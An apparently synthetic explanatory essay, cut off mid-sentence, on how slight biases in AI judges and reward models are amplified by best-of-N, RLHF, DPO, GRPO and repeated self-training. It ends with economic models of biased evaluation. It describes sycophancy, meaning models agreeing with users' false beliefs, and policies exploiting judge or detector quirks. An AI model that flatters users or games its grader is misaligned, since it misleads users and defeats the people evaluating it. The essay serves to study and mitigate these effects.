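# How small biases in AI judges grow through selection and training

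## What an AI judge is and how its scores are used

An AI judge is a model that rates another model's output, either by scoring it or by picking the better of two answers. Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair has a harmless feature, such as a bulleted list, a friendly opening line, or a mention of some creature. An unbiased judge would pick the answer with the feature 50% of the time, but this one picks it 53% of the time.

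Nobody would notice a judge's slight preference for bulleted lists in a single pair of answers. But developers use judges' scores to decide which answers users see, which texts a model learns from and which behavior training rewards. After enough of these decisions, a new model may put bulleted lists into nearly everything, though many slight preferences stay slight. Whether a preference grows depends a good deal on how developers connect the judge to the model it scores.

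### Two kinds of judge

One kind of AI judge is an ordinary language model that is prompted to grade, with no change to its weights. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. The other kind is a reward model, which developers train on many pairs of answers, each labeled with the preferred one. The trained model gives any answer a single number that represents how much the labelers would prefer it.

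When developers have an answer key, they often need neither human nor AI judges. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Short stories and brainstorming sessions have no answer key, so researchers have used language-model judges instead, as *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. Cost is another reason to use AI judges. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant), Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

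### Where the scores act

The simplest use of a judge's scores is best-of-N, which doesn't change any model. A system draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers per prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, a level many teams would accept. But its picks captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have achieved over random ones.

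The reason is that most of the agreement between the judge and the reference came from differences between prompts. Some prompts draw poor answers from every model, and both gave those answers low scores, but that doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers ended in a tie because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores. When Landesberg asked the judge directly which of two answers was better, on a separate set of matched pairs, the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. If a judge can barely tell four answers apart on quality, a small bias toward bulleted lists may decide which one wins.

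Developers also use judges' scores to choose training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) formally describes a common recipe in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and then trains only on those with the correct answer. Where there is no correct answer, developers can keep the responses that a judge scores above a threshold. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that if a bias adds b to the scores of candidates with some feature and subtracts b from the rest, a candidate without the feature needs an unbiased score 2b higher than one with it to be kept. The next model then trains on data in which the feature is more common than it was in the original responses.

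A developer can also have a judge compare two versions of a model over thousands of prompts and release the winner. Arbuzov points out that when the same judges score every model, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change which model wins. A bias toward lists, for example, matters only if one version writes more lists than the other. According to Landesberg, overall correlation can be a good measure for this purpose, even though it was misleading for best-of-N.

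That leaves reinforcement learning, where the score becomes the thing that training maximizes.

### From comparisons to rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, a judge or a program scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward those that scored well.

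Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its scores from people's comparisons. In the OpenAI pipeline that Wang and colleagues describe, developers first trained a model on human demonstrations. They then sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt, had people rank them, and broke each ranking down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links such pairs to scores:

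P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward, the number that the reward model gives to a response. The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people made. The formula can also be used in reverse to convert a preference into a reward gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) does this for a preference that moves from 50% to 53% and finds a gap of about 0.12.

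With the reward model in hand, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training can lead the policy to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

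Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same process, except that a model makes the comparisons. Lambert traces the first documented large-scale use to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method for its Claude models, and reports that RLAIF became the default after some early debate. People still provide some preference data, and leading laboratories treat this human data as a competitive advantage.

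Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining terms give the chance that A beats B using the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the labeled pairs. An auditor then has no separate reward model to examine. The labeler, human or machine, is still the judge, and the policy learns any bias in the labels directly.

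With rubric-based rewards, a newer arrangement, developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge checks them one at a time instead of giving one overall verdict. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small example with 402 instruction-following prompts, an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Because these scores came from the same judge used in training, the rise shows that the model got better at satisfying that judge. A check with a second judge also showed improvement, but it used newly generated responses, so it could not show how much of the gain was specific to the first judge's preferences.

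Rubrics narrow the judge's discretion, but its scores can still be wrong. The verdicts on separate criteria have to be combined into one number, and Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that quite different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same reward. The criteria themselves may also be flawed. If a rubric asks for "clear structure" and the judge reads that as bullet points, its preference for bullet points still affects the score through that criterion.

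### Bias and noise

A judge's scores contain two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is a systematic difference in score that depends on a feature of the output rather than its quality. Noise is error that, among outputs of the same true quality, is independent of their features.

Suppose two answers both deserve 7 out of 10, but only one has a bulleted list. The judge's score varies randomly by about 1 point from reading to reading, and the list adds 0.2. On a single reading, the random error is usually larger than the list's bonus. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings, to about 0.1 after 100 readings and 0.01 after 10,000. The bonus stays at 0.2 because the list raises the score on every reading.

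Training a reward model does this averaging whether or not anyone intends it. The model learns from thousands of comparisons, so random mistakes largely cancel, but the 53-to-47 tilt remains. Over 10,000 comparisons, the tilt gives the answer with the list 300 more wins than an even split would, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 50. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same argument about human raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. Independent deviations around a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction carries into the reward. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the size of that shift in real RLHF data.

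Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. This is more folklore than measurement, but if it is roughly right, switching to AI judges reduces noise, which averaging would have removed anyway, and adds bias, which averaging does not remove.

An obvious response is to ask several different judges, in the hope that their biases differ and cancel. How far this works depends on how alike they are. If the biases of k judges correlate at ρ, Arbuzov shows, the panel removes bias about as well as

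k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 do the work of 1.1, while their noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's scores look much steadier and lean almost as far as before.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to the errors of real models. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and labeled whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A label counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Item difficulty, which can make even unbiased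 judges err together, explained little of the panel's shortfall. In about half of the unanimous mistakes, the models saw a contradiction that people did not, which looks like a shared bias.

Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) splits a panel's error into two parts. The first is the square of the panel's average error, which remains no matter how many judges share it. The second is the variation around that average, which adding judges reduces only to the extent that their errors differ. Li, Yu and Li estimate by extrapolation that 32 judges had already reached 94 to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar judges could achieve.

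Averaging can remove a bias if evaluators can make it favor each answer in turn. Many judges favor whichever answer comes first (or second), so evaluators show each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels the position bias. Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less biased by order and length, but still biased.

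### Amplification

Amplification occurs when training changes how often a model shows a feature by a large amount compared with the judge's preference for that feature. A judge that prefers the answer with the list 53% of the time produces a reward gap of 0.12. If the policy starts out equally likely to give the answer with or without the list, the exact solution behind DPO multiplies the odds of the list by e^(0.12/β). The ideal policy then uses the list 53% of the time at β = 1, matching the judge, but 77% at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.05. Real training stops short of this ideal, and a real prompt has far more than two possible responses, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

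We therefore can't tell much from a measured bias without also knowing how strongly training selects on it. Selection pressure increases with more candidates in best-of-N, a smaller β, and, until the policy reaches its optimum, longer training. The bias can also change during training, because the judge scores outputs it wasn't tested on. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a checker without an answer key that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

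Training setups also differ in whether the results feed back into the judge. With a fixed judge and a fixed reference model, the KL penalty limits how far a given reward gap can move the policy. In a closed loop, developers use the trained model's outputs to update the judge, its data or the reference model, so that limit can change. Wang and colleagues describe such a loop in Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which the company retrained its preference models and policies roughly every week on fresh feedback about deployed models. People supplied that feedback, which gave the loop an outside check that is missing when a model also supplies the labels.

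Tests of judges on fixed outputs can show how large a bias is, but may understate what a policy will find in training. Training experiments can show whether optimization enlarges the bias, and self-grading experiments can show whether it compounds. Experiments on beliefs can show whether what a model believes about its grader changes its behavior. Deployed cases can show that these effects occur outside the laboratory, though seldom exactly why. Trials of remedies can show which step in the process can be blocked.

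## The mathematics of selecting on a slightly biased score

We can calculate how much training enlarges a judge's slight preference from the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty. The solution takes only a few lines to derive, and it explains much about which small biases stay small.

### How training reweights responses

Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the policy, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

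average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the average runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), so the two terms combine into

−β × average of log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator's values add up to some number Z and not to 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

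π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and turns the objective into β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself.

Z cancels when we compare two kinds of response. If one kind has a reward higher by some gap, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(gap/β). A response that the reference model could never produce still has zero probability after training.

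Suppose a judge prefers answers with some feature 52.5% of the time over equally good answers without it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. If β is 0.1, the strength of selection, 1/β, is 10, and training multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(0.1 × 10), or about 2.7. A feature found in 1% of the reference model's answers would then appear in 2.7% of the trained model's answers, and one found in 50% would appear in 73%.

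### When a behavior becomes more common

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so we need a version of this result that doesn't assume everything else is equal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply one. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's view even when the view is wrong, but the result holds for any behavior that someone can measure. (They use the letter β for the strength of selection, so the β of 0.1 above would be 10 in their notation.)

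Let g(y) be the measurement, for example the number of words in a response, or 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Under the best policy, the average of g is the reference model's average of g × e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the reference model's own responses. A behavior becomes more common if, in the starting model, it tends to occur in the responses with high exponential weights. When selection is weak, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is roughly Cov(g, r) / β. In principle, then, a developer can predict the direction of drift before training by sampling from the starting model and scoring the samples.

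For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the feature's original share, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among responses with the feature, and m₀ is the average among the rest. Equivalently, training multiplies the feature's odds by m₁/m₀. If the feature adds a fixed bonus to responses that otherwise score alike, m₁/m₀ equals e^(bonus/β), as in the invented example.

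The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature at 50% and about 0.01 for a feature at 1%, so the same bias moved the common feature by 23 percentage points and the rare one by less than 2. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is so confident in a fact that it almost never agrees with a user who denies it, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify. But a before-and-after test of a rare behavior may show almost no change even though the behavior's odds have nearly tripled, which matters if another round of training follows.

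Actual training may also be slow to reach the optimum for a rare feature. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which sample responses and raise the probability of those that beat the average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that an output's effect on the policy scales with its current probability, so wrong rewards for improbable outputs make little difference in a training run of limited length. In the simplest case, with two outputs that share no features, their equation implies that an output's log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly when its probability is 1% than when it is 50%. The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients. In experiments on real language models, accuracy measures that accounted for how much each error harms training usually predicted the outcome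 of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but their predictions were sometimes still weak.

### Spreading without being favored

The covariance can be positive even if the judge gives no reward for the feature itself. Suppose half of a model's answers are careful and half are careless. Lists appear in 30% of the careful answers and 10% of the careless ones, so 20% of all answers have a list. The judge gives careful answers 0.2 more reward than careless ones, with or without lists. With β at 0.1, training raises the share of careful answers from 50% to 88%, and the share of answers with lists from 20% to 28%.

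A rise in some feature after training is therefore weak evidence that the judge was biased toward it. In this example, lists can never exceed 30%, their share among careful answers, however strong the selection. If the judge also gave lists a small bonus of their own, their share would approach 100% as selection got stronger. Comparing scores for equally good answers with and without the feature shows whether the judge favors the feature itself.

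A feature that the judge slightly favors may even become rarer under selection if the starting model uses it mostly in bad answers.

### Strong selection acts on the extremes

Comparing average rewards gives the right direction only when selection is weak. As β shrinks and selection strengthens, the highest rewards dominate the average of e^(r/β), so a few responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

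Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of selection reverses as selection gets stronger. For example, every answer with the feature might earn a reward of 1, while 99% of the answers without it earn 0 and 1% earn 2. Answers with the feature then earn 0.98 more on average, and weak selection makes the feature more common. Once 1/β passes about 4.6, however, the few answers that earn 2 outweigh this advantage, and the feature becomes less common. When 1/β is 10, training cuts the feature's odds to about 1/220 of their starting value.

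Differences in spread have a similar effect. If rewards follow a bell curve in both groups, the log of m₁/m₀ is

gap/β + (difference between the two variances) / (2β²)

The variance term has β squared in the denominator, so it dominates as selection gets stronger. Suppose the feature brings no bonus, so an audit that compares only mean scores would find no bias. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.30 among answers with the feature and 0.25 among answers without it, training with β at 0.1 still multiplies the feature's odds by about 4, more than the bonus of 0.1 did.

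### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has its own version of the covariance result, and this one describes the procedure exactly, without assuming that training has reached an optimum. Let U be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response. The response wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Shapira and colleagues therefore get

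change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With 16 candidates, a response at the 90th percentile is 3.3 times as common among the winners as in the original distribution, while a response at the median almost never wins. With N candidates, no response can become more than N times as common in one round.

How much does a small bonus matter here? Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, and a rare feature adds b standard deviations to a response's score. Among responses that score z standard deviations above average, the feature is about 1 + b × z times as common as it is overall. The winner lies m_N standard deviations above average, on average, so for small b best-of-N multiplies the feature's share by about

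1 + b × m_N

For normally distributed scores, m_N is about 1.03 with 4 candidates, 1.77 with 16 and 3.24 with 1,000. The effect of a small bonus therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 16 to 1,000 less than doubles it.

The spread of the scores often matters more, because b measures the bonus relative to that spread. With a bonus of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, best-of-16 multiplies the feature's share by about 1.18. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the multiplier is about 1.35. If all 16 candidates would score the same without the bonus, one with the feature wins whenever the group includes one. A feature found in 1% of candidates then appears in 15% of winners, which is the chance that at least one of 16 candidates has it.

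A given bias affects selection more as a model's answers become more alike in quality. The same judge might do little harm when selecting among a weak model's uneven answers, but considerably more once the model has improved.

Random error in the judge's scores increases their spread, which weakens the bonus's effect on selection. In this model, it also reduces the gain in quality by the same factor, so it isn't much of a remedy.

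### Rewards normalized within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, builds this dependence on spread into the training signal. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes an answer's probability up or down.

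Suppose a group has eight answers that would tie, except that one gets a bonus of size ε for some feature. The mean exceeds the tied score by ε/8, so the favored answer is 7ε/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is √7 × ε/8. Dividing the favored answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation cancels ε and gives a normalized score of √7, or about 2.65. The other seven answers each get about −0.38.

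The favored answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. A group with one correct answer worth 1 and seven wrong answers worth 0 produces the same eight advantages, so training pushes as hard toward the feature that earns the bonus as it would toward a correct answer. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantage shrinks when the bonus is smaller than that constant.

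A rare feature doesn't get this push often. If 1% of answers have it, about 7% of groups of eight contain exactly one such answer, and most of the rest contain none. The effect also occurs only when the model's answers to a prompt are about equally good (or equally bad), which happens more often as training succeeds. If the answers differ a lot in quality, those differences set the standard deviation and the bonus is a small part of the advantage.

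If the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation ten times the size of the bonus, exact ties disappear and the favored answer's advantage averages only about 0.09. Noise still pushes some answer up in each group, but these pushes point in different directions and largely cancel over many groups. A very consistent judge has too little noise to dilute the bias this way. The effect is harder to predict when the judge gives coarse scores, like the one in Landesberg's test. Rounding usually removes a slight bias, but when the bias tips one answer over to the next score, that answer may get the full advantage of 2.65.

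Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With a bonus of 0.01, the favored answer's advantage is then 0.00875, compared with 0.875 for the single correct answer in the other group. The bias remains, but its effect is again proportional to the size of the bonus. However, prompts whose answers have small, real differences in quality also get less weight.

### Sycophancy as a test case

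In RLHF, the reward gap comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. They convert the labelers' preference for each pair into log-odds, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' choices exactly, this average equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers.

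Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward when reward is measured in log-odds. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat correcting answers 55% of the time, and the remaining 5% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 52.3% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.04 lower than that of correcting answers, because the rare heavy losses pull the average down. Very weak selection would therefore make agreement slightly less common. With β at 0.1, however, training would multiply the odds of agreement by about 7, because it would nearly eliminate the terrible answers while favoring the other agreeing answers over correcting ones.

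If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, Shapira and colleagues can still guarantee a positive gap, but only when the labelers' tilt is large relative to the reward model's errors. This makes the guarantee weak for small biases. If all the preferences lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point is enough to void the guarantee for a tilt of 52.5 to 47.5, though the bias may well survive.

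To measure how common such gaps are, they took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and used prompts in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across three reward models of quite different sizes, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

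On most prompts, then, the reward models favored the correction. That fits the rest of the theory, in which the same training can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others. To check this in the second test, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, then ran best-of-N on a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

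The best-of-N result follows partly from the setup, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the winners. But the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's staged answers carried over to another model's ordinary answers. The comparison of the two versions is a single before-and-after observation, so it can't isolate the cause. The 30 to 40% figure is also hard to interpret, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may differ in style as well as content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length or sentiment.

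They also work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

When the bonus is fixed, λ equals the bonus. The general formula also accounts for the tails, and the penalty exactly cancels the change in odds. The resulting policy is the closest to what RLHF would have produced without the penalty, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model.

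Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical at scale, so they propose a single average value, which keeps average sycophancy across prompts unchanged but lets it vary on individual prompts. The penalty needs a detector that recognizes both stated and implied agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting model. For a feature like lists, some of the increase may come from better answers, so canceling all of it could remove part of the improvement.

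The whole theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model-based oversight to avoid annotators' biases. But the formulas don't depend on who does the judging, so if the AI judge that replaces the annotators has its own bias, training will amplify it in the same way.

### Selecting again and again

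In the invented example, one round of training took the feature from 1% to 2.7%. The optimum stays at 2.7% however long the developer keeps training with the same β and reference model.

Suppose the developer instead starts each new round with the previous round's trained model as the reference. Each round multiplies the odds by 2.7, so the feature's share goes from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and, after the fifth round, 60%. After ten rounds it is above 99%. Five rounds at a β of 0.1 lead to the same optimum as a single round at 0.02. But the change in each of the five rounds looks moderate, and a check that compares each model only with its predecessor would miss the total.

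Models that learn from selected outputs of earlier models go through the same process without explicit reinforcement learning. Image generators such as Midjourney offer users several pictures for each prompt, and the ones users pick end up in later training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this loop. In this analysis, a user picks one of K candidates with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and the next model learns only from the picks. When K is large, t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. The average reward rises each round by an amount that depends on how much rewards still vary, until only the responses with the highest reward remain.

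They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 for training. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as expected. Another run rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. This reward did not specify a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions drifted further apart with each round. Some classes spread because they were correlated with high confidence, which the judge rewarded, and repetition made the effect large.

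Mixing in real images stopped the drift. When curated images made up one third of the training data and real images made up the rest, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original data if the curated share is below 1/K.

The invented feature shows why the mixture matters. Suppose the feature appears in 1% of the reference data and selection multiplies its odds by 2.7 in each round, as before. If a third of each round's training data is curated, the feature settles at about 4%. If half is curated, it settles at about 23%, and if all of it is, the feature approaches 100%. While the feature is rare, selection multiplies its frequency by about 2.7 in each round, and mixing then multiplies the result by the curated share. The product is 0.9 when the share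 is a third and almost 1.4 when it is a half. When the product is below 1, the reference data dilute the feature faster than selection amplifies it. A modest change in the curated share can therefore determine whether a bias stays slight.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies loops in which preferences shift too, but it also gives a minimum speed at which a small advantage takes over when there are no fresh data. With a reward gap of 0.1, four candidates per choice, and the sharpness of users' choices set to 1, the odds of a feature with this advantage grow by at least about 3% per round. At that rate, the feature would need about 165 rounds to get from 1% to 50%. This is a worst case, and larger gaps or sharper choices make the growth much faster, but a feature that is certain to take over eventually can still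 spread too slowly to matter.

### An older precedent: promotions

Social scientists studied repeated selection on a slightly biased score long before AI judges existed. In 1996, Martell, Lane and Emrich published a simulation of an eight-level company in which small gender biases in performance evaluations produced a clear imbalance at the top. Each level draws its candidates from people who won earlier promotions, much as each round of training starts from the previous round's model.

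*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) builds on that simulation and replaces its general bias with specific ones, such as giving women less credit when a project succeeds. In this version, gender explains about 2% of the variation in credit, and men get 3% more credit for a success on average. Every level is half women without the biases, but men dominate the upper levels when they are included. Small biases that apply to every project do more damage overall than a large bias in who gets the rare career-making assignments, because the large bias mostly affects the very top.

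The number of rounds also seems to matter. In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) simulated companies with five to seven levels and found that the smaller ones tended to keep more women near the top. They attribute this partly to fewer competitions between the bottom and the top.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its result requires decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant gap in average ratings, and a low rate of departures unrelated to performance. The bias had less effect when departures depended more on performance. They also found that a difference in how widely ratings vary within each group can matter more than a difference in averages, as it does under strong selection on rewards.

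This process needn't take decades in AI training. At the weekly pace of Anthropic's early RLHF work, twenty rounds take about five months. The assumption that the gap stays constant is more doubtful, since developers replace their judges and change their data between rounds, and a bias that changes direction doesn't compound.

Unlike real people, the simulated employees in Du and colleagues' model never put in less effort after getting too little credit. Men and women both succeed at half of their projects throughout the simulation.

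## Three economic models of how biased evaluation sustains itself

Workers who expect little credit for good work have less reason to learn how to do it, so an employer's initial low opinion of them may turn out to be right. Economists have studied this kind of loop since the early 1970s as part of the theory of statistical discrimination, in which employers can't fully observe a worker's skill and use the worker's group, such as race or sex, as a clue. Employers in these models aren't prejudiced against any group, whereas the economist Gary Becker's older theory traced discrimination to employers' prejudices.

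### Phelps: noisy scores and group averages

Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) compares the employer to a traveler in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The traveler will sometimes miss a good dinner, but the rule makes sense if the hotel's food is usually worse and checking every restaurant would take too long.

In the formal model, the employer gives each applicant a test, and the score equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error. If skill and error both follow bell curves, the employer's best prediction is

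predicted skill = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group average

Here γ is the reliability of the test, the variance of skill divided by the variance of the scores. The employer can ignore the group when γ is 1, but when γ is 0 the score gives no information about skill and everyone in the group gets the same prediction.

Suppose Groups A and B both have an average skill of 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. If an applicant scores 70, the employer predicts a skill of 66 for someone from A but only 60 for someone from B. For a score of 30, the predictions are 34 for A and 40 for B. The test's lower reliability for B hurts that group's high scorers and helps its low scorers.

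Phelps mentions unequal reliability only briefly. His main examples concern an employer who believes that the groups differ in average skill, or in how widely skill varies. If B's average were 46, the employer would predict 58 for an applicant from B who scored 70, and would give the group average more weight if the test were noisier. Phelps adds that the belief may come from earlier discrimination, for example from experience with people whom employers hired on worse terms.

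Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, object that this is hardly discrimination between groups. If A and B have the same average skill, they get the same average prediction, and so the same average pay if employers pay workers their expected output. Average pay can differ if employers dislike uncertainty and pay less for workers whose skill is harder to predict. A high bar for hiring also makes the groups' hiring rates differ. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10, an employer who takes only applicants with a predicted skill above 65 will hire about 4.7% of A and 1.7% of B.

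None of this changes the workers themselves, because Phelps takes their skills as given. Lundberg and Startz (1983) let workers choose how much to train before they apply. In the version that Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out, X units of training add b × X to a worker's skill and cost c × X² / 2. A worker who gains one point of skill scores one point higher on average, but the employer discounts the score, so pay rises by only γ. The best amount of training is therefore

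X = γ × b / c

Workers in A do 80% of the training they would choose if employers could see skill directly, and workers in B do 50%. Group B now has a lower average skill, so employers who know this also pull its members' scores toward a lower average. Phelps had to assume this difference in averages, but here it results from the difference in reliability. The difference in averages disappears if the test becomes equally reliable for both groups, so the bias still depends on something outside the loop.

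### Arrow: beliefs that make themselves true

Arrow, in papers from 1972 and 1973, removed even that difference. The groups in his model have the same abilities and the same costs of learning, and employers can test both equally well. As Fang and Moro describe it, an employer pays a cost r to find out whether a worker can do a skilled job, and pays the skilled wage only to those who can. If a share π of a group has the skill, the employer has to test 1/π workers on average to find one. Competition between employers then leads to

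skilled wage = output of a skilled worker − r / π

For example, suppose a skilled worker produces 10, the test costs 2, and unskilled jobs pay 3. If employers believe that 80% of a group has the skill, they offer it a skilled wage of 7.5, and a worker gains 4.5 by learning the skill. If they believe that only 40% has it, they offer 5, and the gain is 2. Suppose also that learning costs less than 4.5 for 80% of workers in either group, and less than 2 for 40%. Then 80% learn the skill under the first belief and 40% under the second. Each belief is self-fulfilling, because workers respond to it in a way that makes it true.

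Fang and Moro point out a flaw in the model's details. An unskilled worker who takes a skilled job ends up with nothing, so unskilled workers should never apply for one. Employers in the model also pay two equally skilled workers different wages for the same job, which is illegal in many places and fairly easy to detect.

### Coate and Loury: the benefit of the doubt

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, therefore fix the pay for each job and let employers decide only who gets the better job. Each worker has an investment cost, the money or effort needed to become qualified. This cost varies between workers, but its distribution is the same in both groups. Workers decide whether to invest before they meet an employer.

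The employer can't see that decision, only a signal, such as a test or interview result, that tends to be higher for qualified workers. The employer gains by giving the better job to a qualified worker and loses by giving it to an unqualified one, so it sets a hiring standard, the lowest signal it will accept. It sets a lower standard for a group when it believes a larger share of that group is qualified.

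All workers want the better job, qualified or not. What they gain by investing is

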